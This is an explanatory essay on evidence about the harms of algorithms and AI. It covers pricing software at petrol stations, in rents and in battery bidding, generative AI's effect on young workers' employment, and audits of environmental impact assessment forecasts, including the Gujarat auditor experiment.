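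The results count against this, because such a policy should also have raised margins at the brand's stations without local competitors. The 2021 draft also reports a check with a different instrument, the quality of local broadband, which is relevant because most of the software runs over the internet. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger. Broadband is an imperfect instrument because it may improve first in places where business is picking up, although the analysis adjusts for local population, employment and income. The draft's main findings also hold when Shell and the stations that compete with it are left out. Shell had promised in 2015 to match nearby prices for its loyalty-card holders.

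The study is good evidence that German petrol stations began pricing differently around 2017, and that this weakened competition where all the local stations did so. The change was probably the adoption of AI pricing software, though this isn't certain. A public record of which stations used the software would have removed much of the uncertainty.

### Evidence from Sweden, rents and batteries

In *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg (2025) had such a record for Swedish petrol stations from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful of stations used AI. They changed their prices far more often after adopting it, which supports one of the German markers. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This doesn't contradict the German result, because with so few adopters, most probably competed with stations that didn't use AI, and in Germany margins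 didn't rise in that situation either. But three of Sweden's four big chains used simpler, rule-based software from outside suppliers, and algorithms there also reacted faster to price cuts than people did. The German break test may therefore have picked up some rule-based software too.

In the United States, most of the argument about pricing software is about rents. Landlords use software, mainly from a company called RealPage, to decide what to charge. The White House's *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024) estimates that nearly one in four rentals in multifamily buildings uses a RealPage algorithm. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified by hand which management companies had adopted such software between 2005 and 2019. The software led adopters to charge less in downturns and more in recoveries.

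To find out whether landlords were also coordinating, Calder-Wang and Kim modeled tenants' demand and tested whether coordination or independent pricing fitted the data better. Landlords with the same software seemed to set rents as if they were maximizing their joint profit. In the paper, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the resulting markup at $25 a month on each of 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year. In slides for the Federal Trade Commission from the same month, they estimate it at $53 a month, or about $2.7 billion a year, which shows how much such estimates depend on the model. They also say in the slides that they found no coordination between users of different algorithms, and that the results aren't forensic evidence of price fixing.

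Other work on rents suggests less harm. RealPage bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options, in December 2017. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration*, a 2026 paper, cites difference-in-differences analyses that found no market-wide rise in rents from the merger. This is only weak evidence against coordination, because a market-wide average includes many homes whose landlords used neither product, and the merger may not have combined the two companies' software. Managerial Econ (2026), an economics blog, summarizes a theoretical paper by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol in which sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder. Landlords also gain little from coordinating when buildings are nearly full, because a full building can't take in tenants whom a competitor's high rents drive away.

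The clearest evidence on interference comes from Australia, where software bids on behalf of large batteries that sell power to the grid. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, had data on every bid and the company whose software made it. When a battery held back power during the evening peak, he recalculated the market's outcome as if that power had been offered at a lower price. Selling it would often have made money for the battery's owner but reduced the profits of other firms whose batteries ran the same software. The bids were set as though those firms' profits counted about as much as the owner's. As a check, Eschenbaum repeated the analysis with 500 comparable groups of batteries that didn't share software, and none explained the bids as well as the groups that did.

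He estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year, holding all other bids fixed. The effect appeared only when one company's software ran more than about 30 percent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. He found no effect below that share, though the test could have detected one, so a study done early in the software's spread would probably have found no harm.

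## Young workers and generative AI: estimating harm when everyone gets access at once

Researchers studying pricing software could compare German petrol stations that adopted it with stations that didn't. They can't make a similar comparison for generative AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT to every American industry and region at once, on November 30, 2022. People in almost every occupation could soon use it or one of its rivals.

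To find out whether generative AI is reducing young people's employment, economists compare occupations it could affect a lot, called "exposed" occupations, with less exposed ones. Brookings describes several high-profile studies of this kind. In the best known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. They call this a descriptive fact, not an estimate of AI's effect.

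### Scoring occupations by exposure

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use the score from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024), which starts from a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. GPT-4 rated every task. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would also require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks. With four tasks rated 1, four rated 0.5 and two rated 0, the score is

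(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.6

The score describes what a model could do, whether or not anyone in the occupation uses one.

Difference-in-differences then works much as before, except that the score replaces the yes-or-no variable for having the system:

log Y_ot = α_o + γ_t + β·(S_o × After_t) + error

Y_ot is employment in occupation o in month t, S_o is the occupation's score, and After_t equals 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before. The coefficient β measures how much more employment changed in high-scoring occupations than in low-scoring ones. Researchers often sort occupations into fifths by score and compare the top fifth with the bottom fifth, which is easier to interpret.

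This design relies on the strong assumption of parallel trends between occupations as different as software developers and health aides. The low-scoring group also has some exposure to generative AI. If generative AI cut employment by 10 percent in the most exposed jobs and by 2 percent in the least exposed, the comparison would show a drop of about 8 percent.

### The payroll records

The employment data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Job titles were missing for about 30 percent of the sample, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same person's records in other months.

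Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. The 19 percent comes from dividing one by the other:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been with the growth of the less exposed jobs.

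Older workers provide a second comparison. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent, much like employment in other jobs. A general fall in demand for what accountants or programmers produce should have hurt experienced staff too, so it is a poor explanation for young workers' losses. This comparison doesn't exclude a cause that affects only people starting out.

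The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay hardly diverged, though the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Firm-level shocks, and how the estimate has moved

Young people in exposed jobs may simply work for the wrong firms. If a company stops hiring because it can no longer borrow cheaply, and it employs mostly young analysts, its troubles will look like an effect of AI. To remove such shocks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare jobs inside the same firm:

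log E[Y_fqt] = α_fq + β_ft + γ_qt

Here f is the firm, q the exposure fifth and t the month. The constant α_fq accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs, and β_ft accounts for anything that changes a firm's employment of young workers by the same percentage across all jobs in a given month. The term γ_qt is the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firm.

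By June 2026 this gap was 6.8 log points (about 7 percent, p = 0.03) for the most exposed fifth and 11.3 log points (about 11 percent, p = 0.003) for the next fifth. The fall was larger in the less exposed of these two groups, which doesn't fit so well with an explanation based on exposure.

The estimates of 13 and 16 percent adjusted for firm-level shocks and the later estimate of 19 percent doesn't, so the three headline figures don't show a continuous rise. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported the 16 percent in a November version of their paper.

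| Version | Latest data | Gap without firm adjustment | Gap within firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 15% | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | 7% and 11% (two most exposed fifths) |

On a consistent measure, the unadjusted gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in a year. The within-firm estimate has been less stable. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the August 2025 rules for choosing firms to the new data, the gap for the most exposed fifth fell from 11.7 log points to 5.3 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26). The gap for the next fifth rose slightly, from 10.5 to 12.8. Between versions, they had added data, improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. They say the within-firm results are the most sensitive to such changes.

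The smaller figure isn't necessarily more accurate. If a company that adopts AI hires fewer young people in all types of jobs, the firm adjustment removes that effect of AI along with the unrelated shocks.

### Testing the rival explanations

The table below shows the gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25, under different adjustments. The data come from firms that ADP has tracked since 2018.

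| Adjustment for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to rates leaves the gap unchanged. Occupations that depend on borrowing, such as construction, also tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap if anything. The adjustment may miss what happened to office work in 2022, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected the production of goods. But the gap kept widening after rates had levelled off and begun to fall, which also counts against interest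 rates as the explanation.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but this correction can explain only a small part of the gap. In the sample of firms tracked since 2021, the gap is 19.3 points. Excluding computer occupations reduces it to 19.0 points, and excluding technology firms reduces it to 16.6.

Remote work may have reduced junior hiring if firms are reluctant to train beginners they rarely see. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on the ADP records, as closely as they could, and got the opposite result. The link to AI held, while the link to remote work shrank. Until someone explains why the two sources disagree, remote work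 remains a possible alternative to AI as an explanation for the change in junior hiring.

**Education.** Adjusting for degrees cuts the gap in half, and in the sample of firms tracked since 2021 it falls to 5.9 points with a standard error of 7.5. One reason to adjust is that the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared. However, AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which is hard to explain by graduates being less well prepared.

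A general hiring slump hurts people who don't have a job yet. It could also reduce young employment faster in exposed occupations, because more people enter these jobs at 22 or later, after a degree. A warehouse may have hired its 23-year-olds at 18, but an accounting firm will probably have hired nearly all of its 23-year-olds within the past year or two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the second group is small and its numbers fluctuate.

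The hardest objection to answer is that the decline began before late 2022. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, as office workers kept their jobs in the pandemic and others lost theirs. It then fell by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points came before ChatGPT's release and only reversed the earlier rise, while the other 17 came afterwards.

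The researchers argue that if the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic boom, it would have stopped at the normal level, and it didn't. That is a good argument against the boom as the sole cause. But exposed jobs lost ground no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. The decline was 13 points in the 29 months before the release, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or about 0.4 points a month. Roth and colleagues favor an approach that lets trends diverge after a release as much as they did before it, and with that approach the range of estimates would easily include zero.

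Other studies have the same difficulty. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that researchers have found similar effects on young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain "beginning in 2022", but ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

The strongest evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, employment of young workers fell by 9.8 percent for each standard deviation of such use (standard error 1.8). Collaborative use had no clear effect on young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. No rival explanation obviously predicts this pattern. But the classification dates from 2025 and later, so it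 can't show that these uses came before the fall in employment. Generative AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans in some exposed jobs, but the evidence is too weak to say that it accounts for most of the 19 percent.

### Whether the gap appears in other data

ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the main sample leaves out every firm that opened or closed after January 2021. The American Community Survey, a large government survey that covers the whole country, shows a gap of 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The survey's 95 percent interval runs from a gap of 5.5 points to one of 1.1 points in the other direction.

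The gap is similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP records. The sources differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew 25 points faster than unexposed ones in the survey but 7 points slower in the ADP records. The government had changed how it weights the survey's answers, and using unweighted counts of respondents roughly doubles the national gap, to 4.7 points. Even so, the national effect could be much smaller than 19 percent.

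Canadian evidence is mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada, compares other jobs with those that are highly exposed to AI and gain little from working alongside it. Employment generally grew in both groups between November 2022 and December 2025. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports that it grew more slowly among 15- to 29-year-olds than among 30- to 49-year-olds. But growth was also weaker for people without a degree, who tend to have less exposed jobs. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* likewise reports that Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots became available,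 regardless of how exposed the job is to AI.

The Bank of Canada used the national Labour Force Survey to study how often unemployed people find work, and its result was less comforting. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 and 13.9 points in 2025, according to The Logic, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about equal. This matches the American finding that the change is in hiring. But comparing 2025 with 2015–2019 can't show whether the change began when ChatGPT was released, and the bank's researchers don't attribute it to AI alone.

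Hiring is weak for young Canadians generally. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labor market, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. Indeed Hiring Lab found that in Canada, too, the share of people in their twenties with high-paying jobs exposed to AI rose sharply before 2022 and has slipped since.

France's central bank surveyed some 7,000 firms about generative AI in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees reported using it, mainly in support functions, and firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years (Genre and Parpais). These expectations can't show whether young people have already lost jobs because of AI. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, sees a slowdown in young people's employment, but says that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect because too little time has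 passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. It adds that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

Another approach is to measure who uses AI instead of inferring it from the tasks in a job. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links Danish surveys of chatbot use to official wage records and finds small effects. However, workers and firms choose whether to adopt AI, which introduces selection bias. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that anticipation and poor measurement of use are also problems for such studies. A survey of people in work also excludes graduates whom nobody hired. If the harm falls on them, entry-level hiring could fall sharply even if the effects on chatbot users' wages are small.

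### Why the gap doesn't give the number of jobs lost

Suppose 1,000 young people have jobs, half in exposed occupations and half in unexposed ones, and that these numbers would stay the same without AI. AI leads employers to cut 50 exposed jobs. Of the 50 people affected, 40 find unexposed jobs and 10 find no job.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 500 | 450 | −50 |
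| Unexposed jobs | 500 | 540 | +40 |
| All jobs | 1,000 | 990 | −10 |

Employment in exposed jobs is now 17 percent lower than if it had kept pace with unexposed jobs (450 / 540 = 0.83). Treating this gap as AI's effect would imply a loss of 90 exposed jobs (540 − 450), but the true loss is 50 exposed jobs and only 10 jobs overall. The 40 people who moved count twice in the gap, once as a loss in the exposed group and once as a gain in the unexposed group, which stands in for what would have happened without AI. This is interference, as with the petrol stations.

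The gap can also be too small. If the people who lost office jobs spend less in cafés, and the cafés cut 25 unexposed jobs, 450 exposed jobs and 475 unexposed jobs remain. The gap shrinks to 5 percent, even though 75 jobs have been lost in total.

Assuming parallel trends doesn't solve this problem. In the ADP sample, the two most exposed fifths of occupations had about 57 percent of young employment in November 2022. Out of every 1,000 young workers, about 570 had exposed jobs and 430 had other jobs. By June 2026, those numbers were about 507 and 473, a total of 980. Each row below assumes that, without AI, employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage.

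| Assumed change without AI | AI's effect on exposed jobs | AI's effect on other jobs | Net effect per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | −120 | 0 | −120 |
| 0% | −63 | +43 | −20 |
| −2% | −52 | +52 | 0 |

All three rows produce the same 19 percent gap. In the first row, AI has eliminated more than a tenth of young people's jobs, while in the last it has moved some young people to other occupations without reducing their total employment. Those who moved may still be worse off, for example because they trained for a career they can't enter, but a count of jobs doesn't measure that.

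The observed total fell by 1.9 percent, but this alone isn't evidence for any row over the others, because nobody knows what the total would have been without AI. Comparing total youth employment in places that use AI more and less would account for moves between occupations within each place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took a step toward this by grouping American states by how much people there use Claude. Young employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. But this measures only the loss in exposed jobs, and heavy-use states may differ from the others in their industries, their graduates and how much people work from home.

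## What audits of environmental impact assessments found

Economists had years of payroll records on young workers and still couldn't settle what would have happened without AI. People who write impact assessments face that kind of question before a project is even built, when they forecast its effects. Environmental impact assessment is the oldest and most studied form of this work, and AI developers do the same kind of work when they write impact assessments of their own systems. Since the 1980s, researchers have checked the forecasts in old environmental assessments. Many were too vague to check, and the precise ones were often far off.

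### How the process works

Environmental impact assessment began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. Before a federal agency builds, funds or permits a project that may significantly affect the environment, it has to publish a detailed environmental impact statement. Smaller projects get a shorter document. Other governments have since adopted their own versions with much the same steps. A team of specialists consults the people affected, decides how wide an area and how long a period to study, and predicts the project's effects. The team then proposes ways to avoid, reduce or make up for the damage (mitigation) and judges whether the remaining damage is "significant". A public authority reviews the statement and decides whether the project can go ahead.

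*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) quotes a former Indian environment minister on the problem with letting project proponents write or commission their own impact statements: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report." In the United States, a federal agency is responsible for the statement but often wants the project too. For example, highway departments wrote hundreds of the earliest statements about roads they were already developing.

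The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) lets an agency approve a damaging project as long as it has examined the damage closely first. Emerson, a researcher at the University of Arizona, points out that courts have interpreted the law as having limited effect on the substance of decisions. Procedures also vary by agency, according to CATF's *National Environmental Policy Act*.

Often nobody checks an assessment's predictions after the project is approved. *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up* (Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues) cites frequent criticism that official follow-up is neglected or poorly developed, including one description of it as the "missing link". Academics do most prediction audits, working outside the official process. Each team uses its own method, so the results are hard to compare.

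### Three national audits

In an American audit published in 1987, a researcher compared 239 forecasts from a representative set of 29 environmental impact statements with what had happened. Only 30 percent of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast. Almost as many fit the forecast mainly because it was vague. For example, a forecast that a road may have some effect on wildlife is consistent with almost any number of animal deaths. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, and even fewer impacts were unanticipated. The results can therefore look poor or good, depending on whether a summary reports the share of forecasts that were accurate or the share that were wrong.

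An Australian audit published in 1991 left out vague forecasts and covered only critical predictions that contained a number and could be tested against monitoring data. Their average accuracy was 44 percent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This kind of score measures how close the predicted number was to the actual one. If, for illustration, the score is the smaller number divided by the larger, a prediction of 44 tonnes of dust for a mine that released 100 would score 44 percent, and so would a prediction of 100 tonnes for a mine that released 44.

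Average accuracy was 33 percent where the impact proved worse than predicted, and 53 percent where it was as predicted or milder. For the two groups to average 44, about 45 percent of the predictions must have been in the first group:

0.45 × 33 + 0.55 × 53 = 44

The consultants underestimated the damage slightly less than half the time, but their errors tended to be larger when they did. The audit reports this difference as statistically significant. I'm less sure, because the published standard errors (9 and 6 points) give a margin of error of about 21 points on a difference of 20.

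Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, took 865 predictions from 28 British projects and checked them through site visits, interviews and documents. They could audit only 488. For the other 377, the main obstacles were missing data, vague wording and timing. They judged 383 predictions accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. That gives two quite different success rates:

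383 / 488 = 79% of the auditable predictions

383 / 865 = 44% of all the predictions

The true rate is unknown because nobody could check 377 of the 865 predictions. It would be 383 / 865, or 44 percent, if those were all wrong, and (383 + 377) / 865, or 88 percent, if they were all right. Quoting 79 percent as the accuracy of British assessments assumes that the unchecked predictions were right as often as the ones that were checked.

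The British and Australian figures of 44 percent match only by coincidence, because the British figure is the share of predictions that passed and the Australian figure is an average of how close predictions came to the actual results. If every prediction in a sample were off by a factor of a little over two, the sample would score about 44 percent on the Australian measure, but perhaps none of its predictions would have passed in Britain.

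| Audit | Predictions covered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | 239 forecasts | Share clearly close to the forecast | 30% |
| Australia, 1991 | Critical, testable predictions with a number | Average closeness | 44% |
| Britain, 2000 | 488 auditable predictions | Share accurate or nearly so | 79% |
| Britain, 2000 | All 865 predictions | Share known to be accurate or nearly so | 44% |

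The British success rate among auditable predictions may look high next to the Australian score partly because predictions without numbers are easier to get right. A prediction of "a slight increase in traffic" is correct across a wider range of outcomes than a prediction of 400 extra cars a day. If that is part of the reason, an authority that rewards accuracy without also requiring precision will get vaguer predictions.

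All of these audits have a more basic gap. They compare a forecast with what happened, which tests only the forecast of Y(1), the outcome with the project. Harm also depends on Y(0), the outcome without it. Suppose consultants forecast that a dam will reduce the fish in a river from 1,000 to 900. Ten years later a researcher counts 900 fish and marks the prediction as accurate. But if the number would have risen to 1,200 without the dam, because a factory upstream had closed, the dam reduced the number of fish by 300, not 100. To find that out, the researcher would need to compare the river with similar rivers without dams, again using difference-in-differences.

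### Mines that polluted more and employed fewer people

For *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (2006), Kuipers, Maest and colleagues identified 183 major American mines for metals such as gold and copper that had operated since 1975. Of these, 137 were subject to NEPA. The team obtained and reviewed documents for 71 of those 137, then compared predicted with actual water quality at 25. Getting the documents took about 16 months, partly because no single archive held them. Some states kept their water records only as disorganized paper copies.

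One team found that mines commonly damage water quality, most often because mitigation fails. Errors in describing the site's rock or water flow were another important cause. *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, by the same team, reports that water quality problems occurred at nearly all the mines that were close to water and had a moderate or high potential to release acid or other contaminants. Consultants can identify both risks before mining begins.

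Earthworks, which supported the study, adds that problems were worse than predicted at the vast majority of mines and that nobody adjusted the models afterwards. Earthworks campaigns against the damage that mining does, so it had a stake in the result, but regulators and industry consultants commented on drafts. I have more confidence in the finding that mitigation often fails than in any exact failure rate, because 25 mines is a small sample and good water records may be more common where regulators already suspected a problem.

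Proponents also forecast benefits, and researchers check those even less often. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, examined three coal mines in British Columbia, all in the habitat of endangered caribou. The approvals rested on a trade-off between economic gains and environmental damage. The mines produced only 59 percent of the forecast employment and 34 percent of the forecast corporate tax revenue. Overstated benefits can get a harmful project approved as easily as understated harms can, and an audit of environmental predictions alone would not detect the overstated benefits. However, the three mines are not independent tests, because they all sell coal and a single fall in its price could have made all the forecasts wrong.

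### How significant damage becomes insignificant

If mitigation is what usually fails, consultants should assess it carefully. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examines 68 statements, most of them begun between 2012 and 2015, from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. About a fifth of the statements gave the significance of each impact both before and after mitigation. Their writers proposed remedies for 447 significant impacts and judged that 425 of these would no longer be significant after mitigation.

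According to the statements, mitigation would solve 95 percent of the serious problems. Singh and colleagues found no statement whose writers had assessed both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. In the typical jurisdiction, between 5 and 11 percent of the measures included wording such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether the developer would do anything.

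A statement whose forecasts are accurate can also miss nearly all of the harm if it covers too short a period. Nine of the statements concerned mines at risk of acid drainage, in which exposed rock turns water acidic, and which can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Eight of the nine covered only the short term, and most stopped between zero and four years after closure.

Singh and colleagues also found that every statement relied on professional judgment for most or all of its decisions about significance. In 69 percent, the writers didn't clearly describe the criteria they had used. Only 4 percent considered that several impacts together might do more or less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

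Across the seven jurisdictions, the median statement listed just two significant impacts from the project itself. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean the process had already stopped the worst projects, or that the methods are biased against finding significant damage. They compared the statements with scientific standards, not with what later happened at the sites, so they can't tell which explanation is right. By the time they collected their data, authorities had approved 78 percent of the projects and rejected 4 percent, with the rest undecided. The low rejection rate is consistent with both explanations.

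### Telling bias from difficulty

Effects on nature are hard to predict, so an inaccurate forecast doesn't prove bad faith. The University of East Anglia describes research finding that a planned airport in Portugal could affect more than ten times as many black-tailed godwits, a wading bird, as its impact assessment had estimated. The assessment hadn't allowed for the birds' movement between sites. The error favored the airport, but a consultant with no stake in the project could easily have made it.

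The evidence that predictions were biased is mixed. Biased errors should mostly favor the proponent, rather than fall on both sides of the truth as unbiased errors should. The Australian errors went in both directions about equally often. The American mines did more damage than predicted and the Canadian ones brought fewer jobs than predicted, as one would expect from bias.

But the approval process can make forecasts seem biased toward the proponent even when they aren't. Suppose that 100 projects would each do 10 units of damage. Honest consultants forecast 8 units for half of them and 12 for the other half, and the authority approves only those with a forecast below 10. All 50 approved projects then do 2 units more damage than predicted, although the average forecast across the 100 was exactly right. Researchers can audit only the projects that were built, so they would find what looks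 like consistent bias toward the proponent. This probably can't explain much where authorities reject only 4 percent of projects, unless most of the selection happens earlier, when developers drop their least promising plans.

A better test would change only whom the consultant answers to. Duflo and colleagues ran such a test in India, on audits of industrial pollution. The auditors measured existing pollution, so the difficulty of prediction couldn't affect their results.

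### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hired and paid an audit firm, which visited in three seasons to measure pollution and sent its report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To deter cheating, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

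Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. At a textile plant, the most common type of factory, an audit should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. In 2005 a group of industrialists sued to end the scheme, complaining that the board never did anything with the reports. The High Court ruled against them in 2010 and told the board to follow up, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

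Duflo and colleagues, working with the board, ran their experiment in 2009 and 2010 at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new audit rules and kept 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the others got 35,000 or 40,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

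Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance or passing the results to the board. The table is calculated from the published estimates and covers eight air and water pollutants.

| Readings over the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
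| According to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference (points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the colleges found, compared with 86 percent as many under the new rules. The excess of clean readings fell by 23.4 points, or 81 percent, with a standard error of 3.9 points.

The pattern of false readings suggests more than carelessness. For particulates such as soot, 73 percent of auditors' readings under the old rules were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19 percent of the back-checks were in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit. Careless measurement would have scattered the readings in all directions, but they clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors wanted the plant to pass without looking suspiciously clean.

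Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when working under the new rules. This suggests that the new scheme did not simply attract more honest firms, and that honesty depended more on the terms of the job than on the firm doing it.

### Whether the factories polluted less

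About six months after the last audit, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (standard error 0.10). Most of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.16). Air pollution was only 0.05 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.06).

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, no more than the standard error. The improvement seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board punished them more severely. Severe penalties, such as closure notices or orders to cut off the electricity, made up less than 10 percent of the board's actions when its inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, and more than 70 percent when they found it above ten times the limit.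 A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from a truthful report, and seems to have carried on as before.

The size of the effect also depends on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because the plants with those readings had long records of violations and the readings are probably real. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' network, J-PAL, reports a 28 percent reduction for "air and water pollutants". That sounds broader than the published result, in which the effect on air pollution is indistinguishable from zero.

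The experiment tested the new rules only as a package. The accuracy bonus may have mattered, because reported pollution under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when the bonus began. But the timing wasn't randomized, so something else that year could have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately, and checks alone would have little effect while a reputation for leniency still brought in customers.

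The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The state adopted the idea, and software now assigns the auditors. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the board approved changes in 2012 and cited the research in its revised scheme of January 2015. India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. It is less certain whether the effect has lasted. The experiment covered two years, and the researchers worry that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

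The Gujarat study is the best evidence available that whoever pays for a report influences what gets written. It applies to impact statements only by analogy, although Duflo and colleagues draw the connection themselves. A government could assign consultants at random and pay them from a common fund, as Gujarat did. Back-checking is harder, because an engineer can measure a chimney again within a fortnight, but it may take ten years to find out whether a forecast was right, long after the consultant has been paid. A government could immediately check the baseline, such as how many birds are on the site today.

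### Whether assessment helps even when its forecasts miss

Defenders of environmental assessment have a point when they say that accuracy is the wrong test, because the purpose of a forecast is to influence a decision. If consultants warn that a road will destroy a wetland and the developer moves the road, the damage never happens, and a careless auditor would count the warning as a mistake. If the developer abandons the project, there is nothing to audit. Kuipers and colleagues mention four major mines whose developers withdrew after the NEPA process was complete, though a fall in metal prices could also have led them to withdraw.

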